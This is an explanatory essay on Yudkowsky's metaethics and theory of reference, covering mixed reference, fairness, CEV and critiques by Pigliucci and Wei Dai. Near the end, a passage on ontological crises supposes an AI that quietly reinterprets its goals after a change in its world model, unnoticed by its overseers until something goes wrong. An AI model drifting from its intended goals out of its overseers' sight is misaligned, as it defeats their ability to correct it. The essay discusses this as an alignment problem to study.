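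The thesis also applies to itself. If physics and logic can't express it, it is meaningless by its own standard and so can't be true. Esar developed this worry by arguing that "'the cat is on the mat' is meaningful" doesn't distinguish between possible worlds, so it can't be a physical claim. Bensinger replied that it can be, because those words might mean nothing in a world where English was different.

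### Yudkowsky's three questions

In the discussion, Yudkowsky separated three questions: what can be real, what an AI should be able to represent, and what people can argue about in English.

Yudkowsky suspects that only universes with a causal structure can be real. Since he might be wrong, he would want an AI to be able to represent a universe with time travel too. People can argue about an even wider range of things, including philosophical zombies, which are physically identical to humans but have no experiences. He is willing to discuss zombies even though he suspects that claims about them have no strict meaning. He doesn't want to dismiss other people's words as noise, but he also doesn't want anyone to take our ability to discuss zombies as evidence that consciousness isn't physical.

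On this account, people can argue about whether "non-physical ghosts exist", but the sentence has no strict meaning. Its denial is true only in a loose, everyday sense, so Esar's argument can't use it as a counterexample. Yudkowsky answers the worry about self-reference by saying that the thesis would itself be a mixed reference. A completed theory would describe a class of possible universes in pure logic, and the thesis would add the physical claim that reality belongs to that class.

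This makes the thesis very hard to refute, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He said that almost anything he could imagine a computable AI referring to would, if real, confirm the thesis. His example of something that would falsify it was a sense of God's presence that no axioms could describe and no computer could reproduce, but that somebody could give to an AI by baptizing it. Bensinger suggested others, including properties that no language can express and true contradictions. Yudkowsky mostly agreed that these would falsify the thesis, but added that any of them might turn out to be expressible when stated more exactly. If someone believes in an irreducible soul, Yudkowsky asks how it works and why brain damage affects it, and the answers may turn the soul into something that logic can describe.

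Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky seemed to be defending two different claims. The first is that some language can express every fact. The second is that a language close to present-day physics and classical logic can do so. Suppose spells worked because the sounds of Latin were part of the basic laws of nature. A programmer could write a simulation of such a world, so it would satisfy the first claim, but few people would say it supported physicalism.

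We could hardly describe clearly how the first claim might be false, but we could for the second. Yudkowsky's bet depends on something like the second claim, because a programmer could easily give an AI a number for the realness of each quantum branch, yet Yudkowsky had agreed to count irreducible realness as a failure.

### Hume, Carnap and Quine

Yudkowsky proposed that physical and logical reference together make up the meaning of every meaningful statement. He wrote that many parts of this idea were not original, but that the whole was, as far as he knew. Readers quickly suggested predecessors. In 1748, David Hume had told people to burn any book that contained neither reasoning about quantity and number nor experimental reasoning about matters of fact.

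The logical empiricists came closer to Yudkowsky's view. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap tried to construct the objects of knowledge from elementary experiences. Otto Neurath objected that science needs a language people can share, which leaves no place for reports of private experience. Carnap moved towards a physical language, with sentences such as "the voltmeter reads 10 volts". His later position combined logic with physics, much as Yudkowsky's does.

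Carnap's physical language was about measurements, while Yudkowsky's physical references extend to particles and fields. Carnap was also proposing a language for science, and he would have dismissed a claim about how many kinds of stuff exist as metaphysics. So Yudkowsky's particular combination is original, especially his use of causal models to explain reference, but the basic division is much older than he suggested. He also complained that mainstream philosophy doesn't enforce the rule against multiplying basic kinds of stuff. A reader familiar with metaphysics answered that breaking this rule is one of the most common objections raised against theories in the field, and that even David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds are real, felt obliged to reply to it.

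Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky would answer W. V. Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The logical empiricists divided truths into analytic ones, which depend only on meaning, and synthetic ones, which also depend on the world. Quine argued that nobody had defined this distinction without circularity. He also held that we test our beliefs together against experience and could in principle revise any of them, even the laws of logic.

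Yudkowsky has a partial defence for arithmetic, since on his account anyone who revises the axioms is talking about a different structure. Everyday words are harder, because nobody has specified their meanings with axioms. This matters more for Bensinger's version, which needs truths about what "ghost" means. He held that these follow from physical facts about the brains of English speakers, but Quine would have asked which of those facts concern the word's meaning and which concern people's beliefs about ghosts.

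### Representing a world that contains you

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), posted fourteen months after the essay, discusses what an AI has to be able to represent. It examines designs that separate a reasoner from its environment, which Bensinger calls Cartesian after Descartes' division of mind and body. One such design is Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that uses every computer program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The method models the world as a program that sends it data, and it cannot represent its own calculations as events in that world. A robot built this way couldn't properly consider the possibility that a falling anvil would destroy it.

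*Building Phenomenological Bridges*, which Bensinger wrote up from Yudkowsky's notes, explains what is missing. An imaginary agent called Cai sees patches of cyan, magenta and yellow, and believes it lives on a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles. To test this belief, Cai needs a "bridge hypothesis" that links the tiles to the colours it sees. It could use a simple one, in which each shade always produces the same colour, but it would then need complicated laws for how the tiles change. Or it could suppose that grey tiles to the north look black, which makes the laws much simpler. Both theories fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colours next.

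So an agent could have a complete physical description and still not know what it should expect to see. A bridge hypothesis can fill this gap without adding a third kind of stuff, by identifying an experience with a certain physical state. The agent needs this hypothesis because its perceptions and its theories come in different formats. Bensinger thus shows that an AI may need more than physics and logic to connect its thoughts to the world, even if the world contains nothing more.

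A commenter under *Bridge Collapse* doubted the flaw was so deep, because humans start out with a dualistic view of themselves and many later revise it. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have since tried to solve the problem mathematically with a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explained on episode 14 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2022).

Another commenter wanted an AI to stay open to non-physical theories, such as the view that the world consists of ideas. Bensinger replied that designers have to decide what counts as a theory of the world, and he doubted that any principle would admit "the world is made of partless fundamental ideas" and exclude "colorless green ideas sleep furiously". But he also saw a danger in defining theories too narrowly, since designers around 1900 might have built an AI that could think only in terms of arrangements of atoms.

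## From apples to "fair", "right" and "should"

*Mixed Reference* ends before discussing moral words in detail. Yudkowsky only promises to take up fairness and goodness next, and adds that a meaningful moral statement can't correspond to physics, logic and morality as an extra ingredient. He tried to show how moral words could be meaningful without that ingredient in *By Which It May Be Judged*, published on 10 December 2012. The title comes from the same conversation in *Hogfather* as the atom of justice. Death tells Susan that people act as if the universe contained some rightness "by which it may be judged". Yudkowsky thinks Susan should have answered that when people judge the universe, they compare it with something logical, which doesn't have to be in the universe any more than the six had to be on the table.

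### Three people and a pie

Three people find a pie at the same moment, in a place nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it. Yancy thinks a third each would be fair. Xannon thinks the fair division gives equal weight to everybody's ideas about what is fair.

Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. Nobody baked the pie or has a prior claim to it, so most of what usually complicates fairness is absent. In this simple case he takes fairness to be a logical function that divides the pie by the number of people:

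F(one pie, three people) = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3)

"A third each is fair" is then a mixed reference, like the remark about the apples. If a fourth person walked up, the same function would output a quarter each. Its output doesn't depend on whether anyone divides the pie that way, much as counterfactual surgery can produce an answer about events that never happened.

Xannon's proposal sounds generous, but it can't serve as a definition. Yudkowsky compares it to "Fzeem is what everyone thinks is fzeem". A small calculation shows the problem. Suppose Zaire maintains that it's fair for Zaire to have everything, and let "equal account" mean averaging the three opinions. With the shares in the order Zaire, Yancy, Xannon, Xannon's answer A has to satisfy

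A = [(1, 0, 0) + (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + A] / 3

so A is (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Xannon's rule therefore works as a voting procedure, though it rewards Zaire for being greedy. But it works only because Zaire and Yancy mean something else by "fair". If all three adopted Xannon's meaning, the equation would become A = A, and any division of the pie would satisfy it.

Zaire might complain that Yudkowsky is winning the argument by choosing the definition. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians do the same when they write down axioms for the numbers. Listeners use a rough idea of equal shares to understand what a conversation about fairness is about, just as they use a rough mental picture of "0, 1, 2, …" for numbers.

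One reader objected that, unlike calling a geometry "Euclidean", calling a division "fair" puts pressure on Zaire to accept it, so defining "fair" looks like a grab for power. Bensinger answered that mathematicians also use their authority to settle definitions, but people care less about the result. He also denied that "fair" must mean "fair according to somebody", in the way that "delicious" means delicious to somebody, because the same reasoning would turn "plus" into "plus according to somebody". That is a good answer about grammar, but it doesn't address the reader's main point, because Zaire could learn from the axioms what Yancy is talking about and still have no motive to hand over two-thirds of a pie.

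Yudkowsky gives three possible causes of a dispute about fairness. One is that people may be applying the same function but make a mistake. Suppose the three are starving and there is only enough pie to keep one of them alive. Equal shares would save nobody, while a three-way draw would save one person and give everyone the same chance. If someone's principles of equity call for the draw but she still insists on slicing the pie, she has made the moral equivalent of an error in division. Yudkowsky stresses that he calls her conclusion incorrect because it doesn't follow from her axioms, not because he disagrees with it.

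People may also have the facts wrong. They may think there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't matter morally. Or they may attach different functions to the word "fair". Yudkowsky says that in this case they merely want different things, rather than disagreeing about a common subject.

In practice it's hard to tell whether someone is misapplying a function or using a different one. Someone who slices the last pie may believe that fairness concerns only the size of shares, in which case slicing follows from her axioms. To find out, we would need to know her axioms, and she has probably never written them down.

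### Recarving the stone tablet

Yudkowsky's argument that rightness is logical starts from a dilemma in Plato's *Euthyphro*. In its modern form, it asks whether something is good because God commands it or whether God commands it because it is good. Atheists often reply by asking whether killing babies would become good if God ordered it. Yudkowsky extends the question to everything physical. Suppose the universe contained a great stone tablet with the moral law carved on it, and somebody recarved it in favour of killing babies. Killing babies would still be wrong. In full, the argument is:

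1. If a physical thing made killing babies wrong, then a change to that thing could make it right.
2. No physical change could make it right.
3. So no physical thing makes it wrong.
4. Everything meaningful is physical, logical or a mixture of the two.
5. So logic makes it wrong.

Step 4 is the Great Reductionist Thesis, and the argument needs it to get past step 3. A philosopher who considers moral truths basic, and neither physical nor logical, can accept the first three steps and add that these truths hold in every possible world. Yudkowsky also offers a more direct argument, that the mark of a logical truth is that nobody can concretely picture a coherent world where it is false. But this test would make it a logical truth that no surface is red all over and green all over at once. Nobody can picture such a surface, yet it isn't obvious that any axiom of logic excludes one. So Yudkowsky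 gives a good reason to stop looking for the tablet, but he doesn't rule out a third kind of stuff.

Readers also questioned step 2. One complained that the atheist's reply appeals only to intuition and assumes its conclusion. Another answered on religious grounds that God could no more command an evil act than arithmetic could prove that two and two make three. A third replied that if God's wishes are the same in every possible world, we can describe their structure without mentioning God, just as we can take the apples out of the multiplication. This reply helps Yudkowsky, since it turns a divine command theory into a logical one.

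### Elegance, vowels and paperclips

Some people feel that a logical function is too dry to be what they care about when they care about goodness. Yudkowsky admitted he knew of no explanation that reliably persuaded them. His own attempt begins with the pleasure he takes in an elegant proof. Simplicity has formal measures, such as Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object), so the feeling that a proof is elegant can be true or false. If somebody rewired his brain to produce this pleasure at proofs with lots of vowels, the feeling would be about vowels, and those proofs wouldn't become elegant.

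Yudkowsky thinks it would even feel different from the inside, "vowelly" instead of elegant. Readers asked how he could know. One described a man who is disgusted by maggots, corpses and men kissing, and who judges right and wrong by his disgust. After therapy, men kissing no longer disgusts him and his moral views change, but disgust itself presumably feels the same as before. Another reader answered that small changes in what triggers a feeling might not change the feeling, but large ones would. Yudkowsky's main argument doesn't depend on the feeling being different, because two feelings could be exactly alike and still track different things.

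The essay discusses Clippy, an AI that does whatever leads to the most paperclips. Yudkowsky says it really is better to do what's right than to make paperclips, because "better" stands for a function that ranks life and consciousness above paperclips. Clippy calculates something else, which Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurph", so it doesn't disagree with us about what is better. It could study our brains, predict every moral judgement we make and still go on making paperclips. Logical facts affect the universe only where some part of the universe computes them, and moral facts would change what Clippy does only if the part computing them also controlled its actions.

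People often suspect this is circular. If someone asks why she should be moral, Yudkowsky answers that "should" already refers to morality. If she asks whether it's *really* better, he replies that "really" must have a truth-condition too, and that spelling it out will produce another ranking of actions. He is right that nobody can ask the question without relying on some standard. His reply gives Clippy no reason to change its behaviour, but he never claims that such a reason exists.

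G. E. Moore's open question argument (1903) says that whatever definition of "good" someone proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether things that fit it are good. Moore took this as evidence that goodness can't be the same as the property in the definition. Yudkowsky answers that people can't read their own source code. When something feels right, the feeling is about things like life, happiness, truth and friendship, not about a function. Even if somebody wrote out the correct function, readers wouldn't recognize it, just as an exact description of how the brain represents blue wouldn't look blue, and they would still ask "but is that really right?" This explains why the question could feel open even when the definition is correct. It would also feel open if the definition were incorrect, so the answer defends Yudkowsky's theory against Moore's argument but doesn't help anyone find the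 function.

### Two labels Yudkowsky refuses

Yudkowsky denies that his view is moral anti-realism, because on his view moral statements are true or false regardless of what anyone believes or carves in stone. Whether this counts as realism depends on how we define realism. It won't satisfy philosophers who expect moral truths to motivate every rational being, since they don't motivate Clippy, the paperclip maximizer.

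Several philosophers had told Yudkowsky that his view resembled "rigid designation", in which a term picks out the same thing in every possible world where that thing exists. On this reading, "right" refers to the function we actually use, even when we talk about a world whose inhabitants use the word differently. Yudkowsky answered that words have no built-in power to refer. If somebody thinks of Euclidean geometry on hearing the sound "numbers", they have connected the sound with a different logical subject and haven't said anything false. He also objected that designation would be a third ingredient beside physics and logic unless somebody reduced it.

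This looks like a misunderstanding. Philosophers who call a term rigid accept that people could have used the word for something else. They mean that once we have fixed what the term refers to, it keeps referring to that when we describe other possibilities. Yudkowsky's baby-killing argument depends on this, because in it he judges the world with the recarved tablet by our standard and not by its inhabitants'.

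### Where do the axioms come from?

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York and no admirer of LessWrong, thought Yudkowsky was exactly right about dividing a pie fairly. But he objected to the claim that morality is logic "all the way down". In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, Pigliucci (2013) wrote that logic needs axioms to start from, and that Yudkowsky had slipped in the assumption that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. He argued that biology justifies this assumption, while logic and physics don't, because morality makes sense only for beings with certain needs and goals, such as social animals like us. He added that calling biology a branch of physics doesn't help, since nobody could produce a quantum theory of social interactions.

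Ian, the first commenter on Pigliucci's blog, suspected that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought. Biology explains why humans care about this function and not about paperclips, but it doesn't determine the function's output. Evolution also explains why people can count, but biology isn't why two times three is six. Pigliucci doubted that Yudkowsky could say this coherently after writing "all the way down". But Yudkowsky had said much the same in an earlier discussion with readers. He agreed that moral reasons physically move him because of the sort of creature he is, but denied that this justifies them.

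The distinction is a problem for Pigliucci, who also agrees that no change to the physical world could make it right to slaughter babies. Human biology is part of the physical world, so if it supplied the justification, a different evolutionary history could have made the slaughter right. Still, he has found a real gap in the slogan, because explaining why the word "right" refers to one function and not another requires facts about human brains. The meaning of the word therefore depends partly on physical facts, even if the content of morality doesn't.

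### Reasoning without proofs

Wei Dai, a LessWrong writer, made a different objection in *Morality Isn't Logical* (26 December 2012). In a consistent system of logic, once we have checked a proof, we can accept its conclusion without worrying that someone will prove the opposite. Moral arguments offer no such assurance. People constantly answer one with another that reverses its conclusion, and someone who heard the same arguments in a different order or mood might reach quite different beliefs. A person thinking about fairness may therefore be moving at random from one conclusion to the next.

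Pigliucci replied that logic also covers inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects mathematical proof. People also disagree about evolution and vaccines, and that is no reason to give up on the facts. This answers the demand for proof but not the worry that moral conclusions depend on the order in which people consider the arguments. Scientists who test a vaccine have methods that should lead to the same result whichever trial they read first, and Wei Dai complains that moral thinkers have no comparable methods.

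Bensinger defended Yudkowsky by comparing today's moralists to the Pythagoreans, who quarrelled over whether irrational numbers existed. However badly the Pythagoreans reasoned, someone like Euclid could still make their subject precise. Wei Dai replied that he had only called careful moral reasoning unavailable so far, not impossible. He also pointed out that making a concept precise takes a different kind of thinking from reasoning with it afterward.

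This last point is central to Yudkowsky's method. The imaginary logician could pinpoint the numbers because his teacher reliably rejected each wrong structure. If someone's verdicts about fairness depend on which argument she heard first, questioning her in a different order will yield a different set of axioms.

Yudkowsky replied that his moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share, and that he doesn't derive his conclusions from axioms. He claimed only that these reasons have an exact description, as would any idealized version of them, and didn't claim to have given an exact description of morality himself. Wei Dai asked whether this meant anything more than that moral thinking is an algorithm. If not, the claim is true of all thinking, including literary criticism. If it means that our reasons form a consistent set of axioms, nobody yet knows enough to assert it. Yudkowsky's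 theory of reference needs only the weaker claim, but his confident answers about what is "really" better need something closer to the stronger one.

There may also be more than one function. A reader of *By Which It May Be Judged* asked who "we" are when Yudkowsky speaks of what we care about, and worried that human intuitions already differ too much for a common answer. Another critic of his ethics imagined an all-knowing being announcing that humanity's morality fits into 80,000 separate, consistent systems. Yudkowsky had accepted that people who seem to disagree morally might sometimes be discussing different subjects. He called this a drastic assumption because it closes off discussion, and preferred to hear the other side's arguments first. Hearing the arguments first is sensible in a conversation, but it isn't evidence that people's functions match.

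### Pointing an AI at values nobody can write down

Yudkowsky cared about this partly because he thought people who trusted in an indescribable morality would build badly designed AIs. But writing the values down is also hard. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. They recommended theories based on what people would prefer under ideal conditions.

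Yudkowsky had already proposed something similar in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this would say that Fred really wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this deeper wish Fred's volition. An AI could not read it directly and would have to infer it from knowledge of Fred's brain and of the world. For humanity as a whole, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together.

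The extrapolation can go wrong in several ways. Its result may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread. It may contradict itself, as when someone wants a banana only while she doesn't have one, which he calls muddle. Or it may be so distant from the present person that she couldn't understand it. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent, because Yudkowsky didn't want a simple majority vote. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement to steer the future towards something specific than to prevent something. If humanity's wishes were too chaotic, the attempt was supposed to fail "visibly and safely".

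An instruction of this kind is a mixed reference, because it describes a function by referring to physical brains and a rule for extrapolating from them. But Yudkowsky couldn't use it to *define* "right". If a drug made everybody want to kill babies, the extrapolation might well give a different answer, yet by his own argument killing babies would still be wrong. The procedure can only be a way of finding the function, and it depends on starting from sound brains.

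Yudkowsky joked in May 2004 that the proposal shouldn't be badly out of date until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight. An update says it took two days, but that the text wasn't far off. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in a version edited in April 2026, still presents the basic idea as an argument that programming in what we *think* we want isn't enough.

*Time to Think About ASI Constitutions* objects that the proposal makes strong assumptions about how far values converge, and that even a coherent result might seem alien or undesirable to people today. A defender on LessWrong replied that Yudkowsky's ethics allows people's extrapolated values to diverge, and assumes only that people would defer to an improved version of themselves, such as one who had slept enough. This answers the objection to the theory of what "right" means, but the designer of a single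 AI for everyone would still have to decide what to do when the improved versions disagree.

Wei Dai returned to the subject in November 2025 with *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*. As an intern in cryptography, Wei Dai had to try to break a random number generator whose inventor had ignored the standard advice that amateur designs are usually insecure. Wei Dai argues that people are similarly welcome to invent new theories of morality, but shouldn't build anything highly consequential that depends on them. Another comment on LessWrong explicitly listed Yudkowsky's theory as one that nobody should rush to build into an AI while most philosophers think it mistaken.

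### When the things we value aren't there

Even a correct description of our values might be in the wrong terms. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (18 December 2012), Wei Dai imagined a robot that collects spare change around a house. It has goals about coins and a model of the world made up of everyday objects. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The robot's goals now refer to things missing from its model, and it crashes. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis* describes a worse possibility, in which an AI reinterprets its goals after such a change and nobody notices until something goes wrong.

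Wei Dai thinks humans are in a similar position. We value things as if the world were divided into ourselves, other people and mindless matter, with pain as a property of a person. None of these is basic in physics. We manage because we keep the old picture and consult physics only when we need it, but this may not work in a future where people have vast numbers of copies or merge into group minds.

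One commenter suggested that we can keep our values by joining two steps together. Let m be the process that turns the world w into our everyday picture of it, and v the process that judges the picture. Then

v(m(w))

is already a judgement about the physical world, with the same form as the formula for the apples. This works where the everyday picture is roughly accurate. But the combined process also preserves every mistake in m, and it has no clear answer when the picture no longer fits, as with half-merged minds.

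Another commenter, Wei Dai, argued that if everything in our picture of the world is real, the Great Reductionist Thesis implies that we can eventually restate our values in physical and logical terms. The hard cases are those where we value something that turns out not to exist. He allowed that such values might have no correct translation, and thought LessWrong readers dismissed nihilism too quickly.

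He didn't regard loss of faith in God as a serious example, because the believer's picture of people and matter stays the same. A reader disagreed, arguing that someone whose only moral axiom is to do what God wants would have no axioms left after losing her faith, unless she switched to doing what God *would* want if he existed. Wei Dai doubted that anyone's values have this structure. He thought that for most believers God's approval is one consideration among many, so when it disappears they keep acting on the others.
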